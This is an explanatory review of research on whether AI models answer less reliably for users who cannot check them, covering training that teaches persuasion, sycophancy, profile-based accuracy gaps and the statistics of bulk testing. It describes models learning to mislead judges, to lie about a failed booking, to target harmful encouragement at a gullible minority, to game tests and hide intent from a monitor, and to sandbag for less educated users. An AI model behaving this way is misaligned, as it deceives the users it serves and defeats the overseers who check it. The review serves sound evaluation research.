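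The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which judges noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

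### Whether the experiment was realistic

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The reading model was given only the start of most passages during training. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to be persuasive even though it cannot learn to be right.

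Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

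Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often shortens texts and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long article.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training misleads people, because a competent developer would let both the model being trained and the reward model read the passage. The 24-point rise in false approvals is a poor guide to what happens in commercial models. But a reward model without the passage also fairly represents a judge who cannot verify an answer, and training with such a judge taught the model almost nothing about being right. The successful rerun gave the passage to both models, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from better judging.

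Another result is evidence against a general effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied "faking", where a model pretends to comply with a harmful request but gives a useless answer. It compared six public versions of models, some trained only to imitate good answers and others also trained on preferences. The preference-trained versions faked slightly less often, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out an effect, and faking is different from persuading a judge that a wrong answer is right.

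### Models that single out the users who reward them

Providers can also train on ratings from their own users, which cost them nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and users simulated by other models. In each of several rounds, the simulated users gave conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings.

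In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

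In another scenario, users asked for support with something harmful, such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model learned to encourage these users and give appropriate advice to the other 98%. It could recognise the 2% from details in their background, which in the main version described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. This let it gain their approval without losing that of the other users, as it would have if it had encouraged every user.

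This is a more troubling version of the problem with informed minorities. A provider has to choose to give careful customers a better model, whereas training on ratings could lead a model to treat users differently without anybody at the provider knowing. The other 98% of users would have no reason to complain, and Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Paid judges are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on judges in general.

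The simulated ratings are the study's main weakness. Williams and colleagues chose how users would react, and they argue only that some real people plausibly react this way. They repeated some experiments with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and saw similar harm, but these models are far smaller than current commercial ones. The targeted users also differed from the others in what they wanted to hear rather than in how well they could spot a mistake. The booking scenario did involve a verification problem, but no user in it could see the error. The study therefore shows that training can make a model treat users differently, but not that it would single out users who rarely detect errors.

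Carroll co-led this study and co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. The two positions are consistent, because Carroll and colleagues accept in the critique that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user ratings has already had this effect in commercial systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

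OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explained that training combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

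The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI ran its usual tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The ratings had helped make the model agreeable, so asking users whether they liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

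The company recognised the problem within days, partly from users' reactions. Flattery is unusually easy to notice once millions of people receive it. If the update had instead made the model overconfident about tenancy law, few tenants would have known there was anything to report.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the human judge with a program that checks a mathematical answer against a key or runs tests on code. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than before. People judging the programs also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

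The programming model learned from an automatic check in both experiments. It became misleading when the check used only the two simplest tests and improved when it had to pass all the tests. The share of errors a judge catches therefore matters more than whether the judge is a person or a program.

Models can also exploit automatic checks. *Truthgate* (2026) cites research in which coding agents, which write and run code over many steps, found ways to pass their checks without doing the task. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only their actions and outputs caught 60%. But when developers trained the model too hard against the monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

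Nobody can write a complete set of tests for advice on an eviction, so the tenant benefits from this training only if its effects carry over to questions that no program can check. There is some hope of this, because a model might learn to work through a problem properly and do the same elsewhere, but it might also learn to take care only where a check is likely.

Bad behaviour learned in one setting seems to carry over to others. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites recent evidence from production systems that a model which learns to exploit its reward in one setting can misbehave more broadly. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviours they trained often appeared in other scenarios. Neither result shows that honesty carries over in the same way.

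Two smaller results suggest that any benefit is not automatic. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding the right choice did not make the explanations convincing, and judges often said they were unsure. The reward depended only on the choice, so training did not encourage better explanations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* compared four models that reasoned before answering with four that did not. The reasoning models faked compliance in 3.6% of cases and the others in 5.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the reasoning models, larger ones seemed to fake more. Developers often teach reasoning with checkable problems, so the comparison bears on whether honesty carries over, but only indirectly, because it tested the use of reasoning rather than the training behind it.

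### Telling a model that somebody will check its work

A tenant cannot retrain the model, but she can tell it that a lawyer will check the answer. A human adviser would then have reason to take more care, but the warning would help with a model only if training had linked such warnings with careful work.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports a test of a related message. The researcher gave 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one version, the instructions said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The model solved 87% of the tasks with this message and 90% without it, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.62). Three of the four types of task were too easy to show an effect, so the comparison depends largely on 15 scheduling tasks. The message also threatened consequences rather than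 announcing a check, and the two may have different effects.

The paper's simulation assumes that agents respond to verification, so the much stronger response it appears to show is not evidence that real models respond. In the simulation, a full set of incentives, including checks, reduced the share of false claims of success from 33% to about 12%. When an agent reports on its own success, the formula sets the probability that it tries to make a false claim at 82% without verification, and at 27% under basic verification if the task is fully checkable. The real models made false claims in less than 2% of tasks, whatever their instructions. The inspection game and Pinter's model of AI inside firms also assume an agent that responds to incentives, so they are not evidence that real models do either.

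Checks can improve a model's work even when they have no deterrent effect. In another part of the same experiment, an external checker returned failed answers with feedback and allowed one more attempt. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%. However, these tasks also went to a larger model that could reason at greater length, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from checking.

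In the credence-goods experiments, telling GPT-5.1 that clients could see the treatment hardly reduced cheating by the default and selfish experts. But clients could not tell whether the treatment was the right one, so these experts risked little by cheating.

*Truthgate* tests the question more directly by giving coding agents impossible tasks and varying one sentence that says their work will be watched. It measures how often the agents cheat and whether the cheating moves to a channel the instructions describe as unwatched. Such a shift would resemble the hiring of relatives in Olken's audited villages.

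Models can react to being observed, though not necessarily by doing better work. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models internally to make them more or less aware of being in a test, with mixed effects on their behaviour. Covas (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between models under five descriptions of who was watching. The variety of the models' vocabulary increased by about 24% to 25% when they were told that human researchers were monitoring them, by 22% with an automated monitor and by 18% with a passive audience. The five conditions differed significantly overall (*p* = 0.031), but this does not show that human monitors had more effect than automated ones.

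Covas measured the wording of the answers but did not measure their accuracy. If warning the model that a lawyer will check its answer makes the answer sound more formal without making it more accurate, a tenant who has no lawyer may find its mistakes even harder to detect.

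## Whether less informed users get less reliable answers

A tenant can get a worse answer than a lawyer in three ways, only one of which requires the model to treat the two differently.

- **Profile gap:** the model answers the same question less well because of who seems to be asking. To show this, a researcher has to send identical questions with different descriptions of the user and score the answers against a key.
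- **Question gap:** the lawyer states the type and date of the eviction notice, while the tenant only asks whether her landlord can throw her out. Here the researcher compares complete and incomplete versions of one question.
- **Use gap:** both receive the same answer, but only the lawyer notices the mistake in it. The researcher gives people the same model and compares their final decisions with one another and with what the model achieves alone.

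The question gap and the use gap can be large even if a model treats everyone alike. Suppose it correctly answers 80% of complete questions and 65% of incomplete ones, whoever asks. A lawyer who asks complete questions and corrects half of the errors ends up with the right answer 90% of the time. A tenant who asks incomplete questions and corrects a tenth of the errors ends up with it 68.5% of the time. A survey of their results would show a gap of 21.5 points.

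### Accuracy and refusals by user profile

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models were less accurate for the uneducated user. They called this sandbagging and suggested that models might do worse when the user seems unable to work out the answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out that the study did not use publicly available models and reported no results without a biography. Without that baseline, the study could not show whether the uneducated profile lowered accuracy or the educated one raised it.

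Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions, with and without a user biography. The biographies described, among others, a neuroscientist from Boston, a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a villager from Russia who wrote in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than without a biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4.

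Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% in either case. Claude declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the fishing, old cars and folk music in his biography. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and judged 44% of them to be condescending or mocking.

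These biographies differed in dialect, hobbies and nationality as well as education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote a second set that varied only education and country, keeping the wording and hobbies as similar as possible. The table shows how often Claude answered correctly.

| User profile | TruthfulQA | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 76.5% | 94.1% |
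| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4% | 94.8% |
| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% |

Refusals count as incorrect answers, so they probably explain part of the drop. GPT-4 showed no significant differences with these biographies. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 89% without a biography to 74% for the less educated American and 67% for the highly educated one. Adding any biography seems to have lowered Llama's accuracy more than the education level it described did.

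Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, did not find the effect. They chose 150 tasks from each of five reasoning tests, checked all 750 by hand for errors and ambiguity, and ran them on six models, with a biography describing the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated", or with no biography. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower with either kind of biography than with none, which is not a significant difference. The models did 0.1 points better for the "very uneducated" user than for the "very educated" one.

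### How both results can be right

Both 2024 studies tested Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement, but the difference in tasks might. Each TruthfulQA question has a popular wrong answer, which a model could give to a user who seems likely to believe it. Sums and logic puzzles usually have no such answer. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama were significantly less accurate for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions written to exploit models' weaknesses, but not on the others. However, popular wrong answers cannot explain Claude's results on the science questions.

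The biographies also differed. Claude's accuracy dropped most for users who were both foreign and less educated, a combination that Vaugrante and colleagues did not set out to test. Its accuracy differed by only about 2.4 points on each test between the two matched American profiles. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, a difference between two runs of 750 questions must be at least about four points to be statistically significant, so the null result does not rule out a small gap in any one model. The six models together give a more precise estimate, which makes an average gap of more than two points on reasoning tasks unlikely.

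Scoring may also matter. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models to give only one of the listed answers, while Vaugrante and colleagues let them reason freely and then write a final answer after a marker. Working through a problem may weaken the influence of the biography, and a request for a final answer may discourage refusals. No study has varied tasks, biographies and scoring separately with the same models, so it is unclear which matters most.

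### Tests of newer models

Few known tests compare how models from 2025 or 2026 answer users with more and less knowledge. The most relevant one measured how complete the answers were, not how accurate. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) sent four questions about quitting smoking to six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April and May 2026. They used twelve user profiles, which combined four ages with three levels of claimed expertise. A program counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement or withdrawal symptoms, each answer mentioned.

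Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than they gave novices. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet, which gave novices an average of 4.17 and experts 2.74. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with 4.72 for novices and 4.92 for experts. But all six models told novices to consult a doctor or another authority more often than they told experts to. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts.

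It is hard to say which group was better served. A lung specialist may not need to hear that nicotine patches exist, and advice to see a doctor may be useful or evasive. The profiles also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not explain the difference. Still, the result does not fit the simple idea that models give their best answers to the people most able to judge them.

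Yousefi and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to give every user the same core facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had sent novices to an authority 43 percentage points more often than experts, and the instruction cut that gap to three points. The gap shrank in every model, and most models also gave more facts, though Grok 4.3 gave fewer. A company building a service on one of these models can therefore change how the model responds to different users without retraining it, but has to test the result on each model.

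Other recent studies give a mixed picture:

- Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models medical questions. Answers to patients and physicians did not differ significantly in length, but both were over a third longer than answers to users who said nothing about themselves. The study did not measure whether accuracy varied with identity.
- *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of harmful drug effects. A small medical version of Llama 3 was more accurate for profiles with little education or unstable housing than for postgraduates and the privately insured.
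- *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals of harmless requests vary with the profile in the prompt, but more with the choice of model. Newer model families mostly refused less often, though newer versions of Gemma refused more.

A larger literature examines race, gender and age. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of these traits in a user's writing consistently influenced answers about medicine, law, government benefits and salaries. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signs of a user's identity, and found that they led to different conclusions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that a model's answer about a politician was blunter when the question was in African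 American English or Singlish than when it was in standard English with a stated identity. A test that uses one kind of biography is therefore weak evidence about users whose identity shows in other ways.

### Why a model might answer some users less well

The profile studies varied the user's schooling, which changes what a model might assume about her beliefs, way of speaking and background, as well as her ability to check answers. At least five explanations could account for a difference in reliability between profiles.

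One possible explanation is that the model imitates the user. Language models first learn to continue text, so a model given a biography in dialect may continue in the same voice. Claude sometimes answered as though it were the user. When asked about a type of egg, it replied as a country boy whose schooling had not covered biology. If imitation is the cause, the effects should be larger when a biography is written in dialect than when it only states that the user left school early.

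A model may give the answer that the user seems likely to believe. This explanation fits the results on TruthfulQA better than those on the science questions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) separated the effect of a user's opinion from that of her profile. When the user stated an opinion about a philosophy question, the accuracy of nine models fell by an average of 14 points, and with a personal profile as well, it fell by 15. In eight of the nine, the profile made no significant difference to how often the model agreed with a wrong opinion. Stating a wrong belief therefore seems riskier for a user than revealing who she is. The two are harder to separate with a longer conversation history. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models can answer factual questions to match a user's past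 conversations instead of the truth.

Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model may be more cautious with users it treats as more vulnerable or more dangerous. Claude refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia about subjects such as nuclear power, weapons and drugs. It also told one user that it did not want to guess and possibly mislead him. Caution may also explain why all six models tested by Yousefi and colleagues named prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds. GPT-5.5 did so in 22% of its answers to them and 88% of those to middle-aged and retired users. According to American guidance, there is too little evidence to recommend these drugs for minors, so part of this difference is defensible.

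The matched biographies are the best evidence for stereotyping as an explanation. Claude answered 92% of science questions correctly for the less educated American and 69% for the less educated Iranian. Their schooling gives no reason to think one could check the answers better than the other, so assumptions about nationality, perhaps combined with caution, are a more likely cause of the difference.

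**A learned response to weak checking.** This is the only one of the five that would be an agency effect. The model would have learned that poor answers are less risky with users who cannot detect them, which could happen if training rewarded it for treating such users differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a related cause in which judges with little expertise may reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs. But a model usually has no information about its paid judges, so these rewards would tend to make it less accurate for everyone.

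The refusals are weak evidence for an agency effect. An agent that wanted to exploit an ignorant client would give her a confident, careless answer, because she will notice a refusal but may not notice the carelessness. Claude also refused the less educated American slightly less often (3.01%) than a user with no biography (3.61%). If a perceived inability to check answers had caused the refusals, his refusal rate should have risen too.

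*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that identity cues changed Llama 3.3's answers without distorting the knowledge stored in the model. Withholding a stored answer might look like the behavior of a dishonest expert, but imitation or agreement with the user would produce the same pattern.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing an agency relation. It had models act as service agents with conflicting incentives and varied how much customers trusted them at the start. Averaged over the trust levels, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 hardly ever deceived customers in most of the eight kinds of service, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models deceived them in many. But a customer's trust may not match her ability to check an answer. To isolate the agency effect,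 researchers would have to vary the user's ability to check and keep everything else about her the same, which none of these profile studies did.

### Whether a model can tell what a user knows

A model can target users who rarely detect errors only if it can recognise those users. Some make this easy by mentioning that they have no legal training. Otherwise the model has to guess, and it may learn little from the wording of a single question.

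Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked GPT-4o to rate the expertise of a question's author on a five-point scale from novice to expert, with "unknown" as a sixth option. They repeated each request five times and measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With a simple instruction, agreement was 41 for questions from one exam collection, where the model answered "unknown" 28% of the time, and 31 for another, where it answered "unknown" 83% of the time. The questions had no real users behind them, so "unknown" was often the sensible answer. The experiment shows that the model's guesses are unstable, but it doesn't measure how often they would be right about real people.

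In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had GPT-4.1 estimate users' expertise. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 for each one. With the best earlier method they tried, GPT-4.1's estimates differed from the students' ratings by an average of 1.16 points. Always guessing "novice" would have been more accurate, with an average error of about 0.95, because the students rated themselves novices for about half of the questions.

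The estimates improved greatly when GPT-4.1 was also given ten other questions from the same student with the student's own ratings. The average error fell to 0.49, and to 0.40 when the model also had data on how the student typed. Experts typed technical terms faster and more steadily. A provider that stores past conversations has many earlier questions from each user but usually no ratings, so the accuracy of its estimates would probably fall between the results with and without the rated examples.

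Expertise also doesn't reliably predict whether users will check an answer. The lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked them up but didn't. A model that took more care with lawyers would not have reduced its risk of being caught by these ones.

At least one large service seems to have adapted its replies little to what users knew. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot replied at a proficient or expert level in 77% of them, and users tended to have a better experience in these conversations whatever their own level. The study measured how advanced the replies were, which is weak evidence of whether they were correct.

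### Questions that leave something out

Sadi and colleagues also measured the question gap. They asked 142 factual questions in full and again with the main subject removed. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo led, and also which tribe "this chief" led. Both versions of each question had the same correct answer, so the difference between them does not depend on some questions being harder than others.

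| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The share of wrong answers hardly changed, because the models often responded with a clarifying question instead of an answer. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. A different mix of answered questions doesn't fully explain this rise, since in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right.

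About three quarters of wrong answers expressed no doubt, and wrong answers to incomplete questions were not significantly more likely to express doubt than wrong answers to full questions. Only 6% of answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed. A user who does not realise that her question was incomplete would therefore learn this mainly when the model did not answer, which happened in a third of cases.

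Sadi and colleagues tested no commercial models and used the lowest reasoning settings available. Fourteen of their questions were faulty even in full, though the gap remained without those questions. Few real users would leave out the whole subject of a question. A tenant is more likely to omit a detail, such as whether the landlord delivered the notice by hand, because she doesn't know that it matters. Her question then looks complete, so the model has less reason to ask for more. The test may therefore exaggerate how much information users leave out but understate how hard it is for a model to notice the omission.

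### People who get less from the same model

The largest trial with members of the public combines the question gap and the use gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used other sources. People with a model's help did noticeably worse than the model alone, and the researchers concluded that people are better off with web searches or their own judgement.

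The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, which is a question gap, and the models sometimes gave misleading information in return. The trial shows that a model's score on medical questions can greatly overstate what the public gets from it. It does not show that less informed people lose more, because it did not compare them with doctors or nurses using the same models. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

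*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. People who trusted chatbots more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. People who were more familiar with chatbots also did worse when the first answer was wrong. A user who rarely detects errors has no good way to choose how much to trust each answer, so trust helps her in some cases and hurts her in others.

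Education provides more direct evidence that people with less knowledge benefit less. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either game theory or the programming language Python. They gave two thirds of them access to GPT while they studied and completed an assignment, then tested everyone without it. Students who just copied GPT's answers did little better in the exam than those without access. Those who tried the problems first, questioned the answers or corrected mistakes scored higher. The trial did not compare the students' performance with that of the model alone.

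In the game theory course, students with more prior knowledge and those from higher-ranked universities were more likely to work in these active ways, and tended to gain more from AI. However, Yi and colleagues randomly assigned access but not study habits, so able students may both question the model more and do better in exams for other reasons. Differences in how students used AI also accounted for only 14% to 19% of the better-prepared students' exam advantage in game theory, and about 31% in Python.

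The Python assignment also shows that a use gap does not depend on the model making mistakes. GPT-4o answered nearly all of the assignment's problems correctly, yet students with more prior knowledge still scored higher in the exam. With a more accurate model, a tenant would miss fewer errors, but a lawyer might still do more with the same correct answer.

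## What testing a model thousands of times can establish

A tenant who cannot spot mistakes in a model's advice still benefits if someone else finds them before she asks. One way to find them is bulk testing, which means running the same model on many cases and scoring the results.

A tester can learn how a model behaves in general, because the same model answers everyone's questions until the provider changes it. An employer who inspects one of a solicitor's letters still has to guess how he writes the others. The tester can also give the model the same eviction notice twice, changing only whether the landlord posted it or delivered it by hand. A solicitor would remember the first version, and he would get tired over a thousand versions. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. By repeating the question,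 the tester can measure how often each happens.

Audits of village roads worked because officials feared the consequences. A tester does not need to threaten the model, because the provider can retrain or withhold it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes tests that can block a new model before wide use by the company's own staff. But the provider is still an agent, so it needs a reason to act on a bad result, and a tenant cannot see whether it did.

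### One test for many users

Suppose a housing lawyer charges $200 to check one answer. She could instead write 500 test questions with an answer key for $100,000. If a million tenants a year ask the model about housing, the test costs ten cents per tenant, and the provider can reuse it on new models until the law changes.

The test estimates how often the kind of answer a tenant receives is wrong, but it does not show whether her particular answer is right. She needs the error rate to decide whether checking is worth her time. More importantly, if the provider fixes the faults the test exposes, she benefits without checking anything.

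This makes testing a public good, meaning that one person can benefit without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. If the fixes are worth an average of $1 to each of a million tenants, a $100,000 test creates $1 million of value, but no tenant would pay $100,000 to gain $1. The villagers in Olken's study had the same problem with checking for missing rock.

A provider can pay for the test because it serves all these tenants at once. But it gains from testing only to the extent that customers and courts reward it, so it has little reason to look for errors that tenants never notice. It may also keep a bad result to itself. Large business customers can test models on their own work, but those tests do little for tenants. Governments, universities and charities are therefore the most likely to provide the tests that low-information users need most.

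A housing charity could write the tenancy test without the provider's help, since anyone can send a model questions, but it would have more trouble finding out what tenants actually ask. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see users' conversations, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models.

### How much a clean test proves

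If a model fails at a rate of *r* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts for an error rate below 0.85% comes from the same calculation.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
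|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

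Common mistakes are much easier to find than rare ones. If a model gets 5% of tenancy questions wrong, 60 independent questions will expose at least one error 95% of the time. Bulk testing is therefore good at finding ordinary bad advice, provided somebody writes the questions, but much less good at finding rare, disastrous errors.

The bound also assumes that the grader, the person or program that scores the answers, recognises every failure. If the grader detects only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*n·d*). For example, if it detects a fifth of them, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean runs is five failures per 1,000 instead of one. More runs can make up for failures that the grader misses at random, but not for a type of failure that it never recognises.

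### Running the same question again

Runs are not independent if they share a question. A model that misreads one question about notice periods will often misread it again, and a model that understands it will usually keep getting it right. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a formula due to Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. A tester who runs each question *m* times divides the total number of runs by

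1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same question. With 100 questions, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so 3,000 runs are worth about 194 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Even a million runs of each question would be worth only 200 independent runs in total. (The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough bound for a test without failures. Such a test also offers no way to estimate *ρ*.)

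Different questions can be correlated too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average score, about three times as large. By that measure, the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. A tenancy test with 500 questions about ten model leases would have the same weakness.

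Reruns are still useful when expert questions are expensive. Miller gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model always gets wrong to questions it always gets right. Answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, as doubling the number of questions would. The housing lawyer's client could therefore run her 500 questions four times instead of paying another $100,000 for 500 more. Further reruns help less, because reruns cannot remove more than two thirds of the variance in this example.

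### Users missing from the test

A large test can miss a failure if it leaves out the people affected. Suppose a model fails in 5% of its conversations with a group that makes up 2% of users, and never fails with anyone else. A representative sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 200 from that group, and about ten of those would contain a failure. A sample of the same size that left out the group would contain no failures.

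The tester would then calculate an upper bound of 0.03%, or 3,000 failures a day at ten million uses. The bound is correct for the users she tested, but across all users the model would fail 10,000 times a day. Testing more conversations with the same users would make her more confident in the wrong answer. This could happen with the model that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its simulated users.

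If the tester knows which group is at risk, she can find the problem with far fewer conversations. Sixty conversations with those users would include at least one failure 95% of the time, but a representative sample would need about 3,000 conversations to include 60 of theirs. She can then multiply the group's failure rate by its share of use to get the overall rate. If she doesn't know which group is at risk, she has to rely on a representative sample, and even ten failures in 10,000 conversations may look unrelated unless she compares the users involved. For tenancy advice, she might compare them by country, language or type of lease.

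### Automated audits

Human testers cannot hold thousands of long conversations, so developers have started to use models as auditors. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how one widely used tool, Petri, works. A person writes a short instruction describing what to test, and Petri 2.0 came with 181 of these. The auditor model then invents a scenario and plays it out with the target model over several turns. It can normally go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

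*AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 of Petri's standard scenarios three times each, for about 318 conversations per model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each conversation for concerning or bizarre behaviour. If no conversation had shown such behaviour and all had been independent, the upper bound on its rate would have been 0.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the bound would have been about 1.9%.

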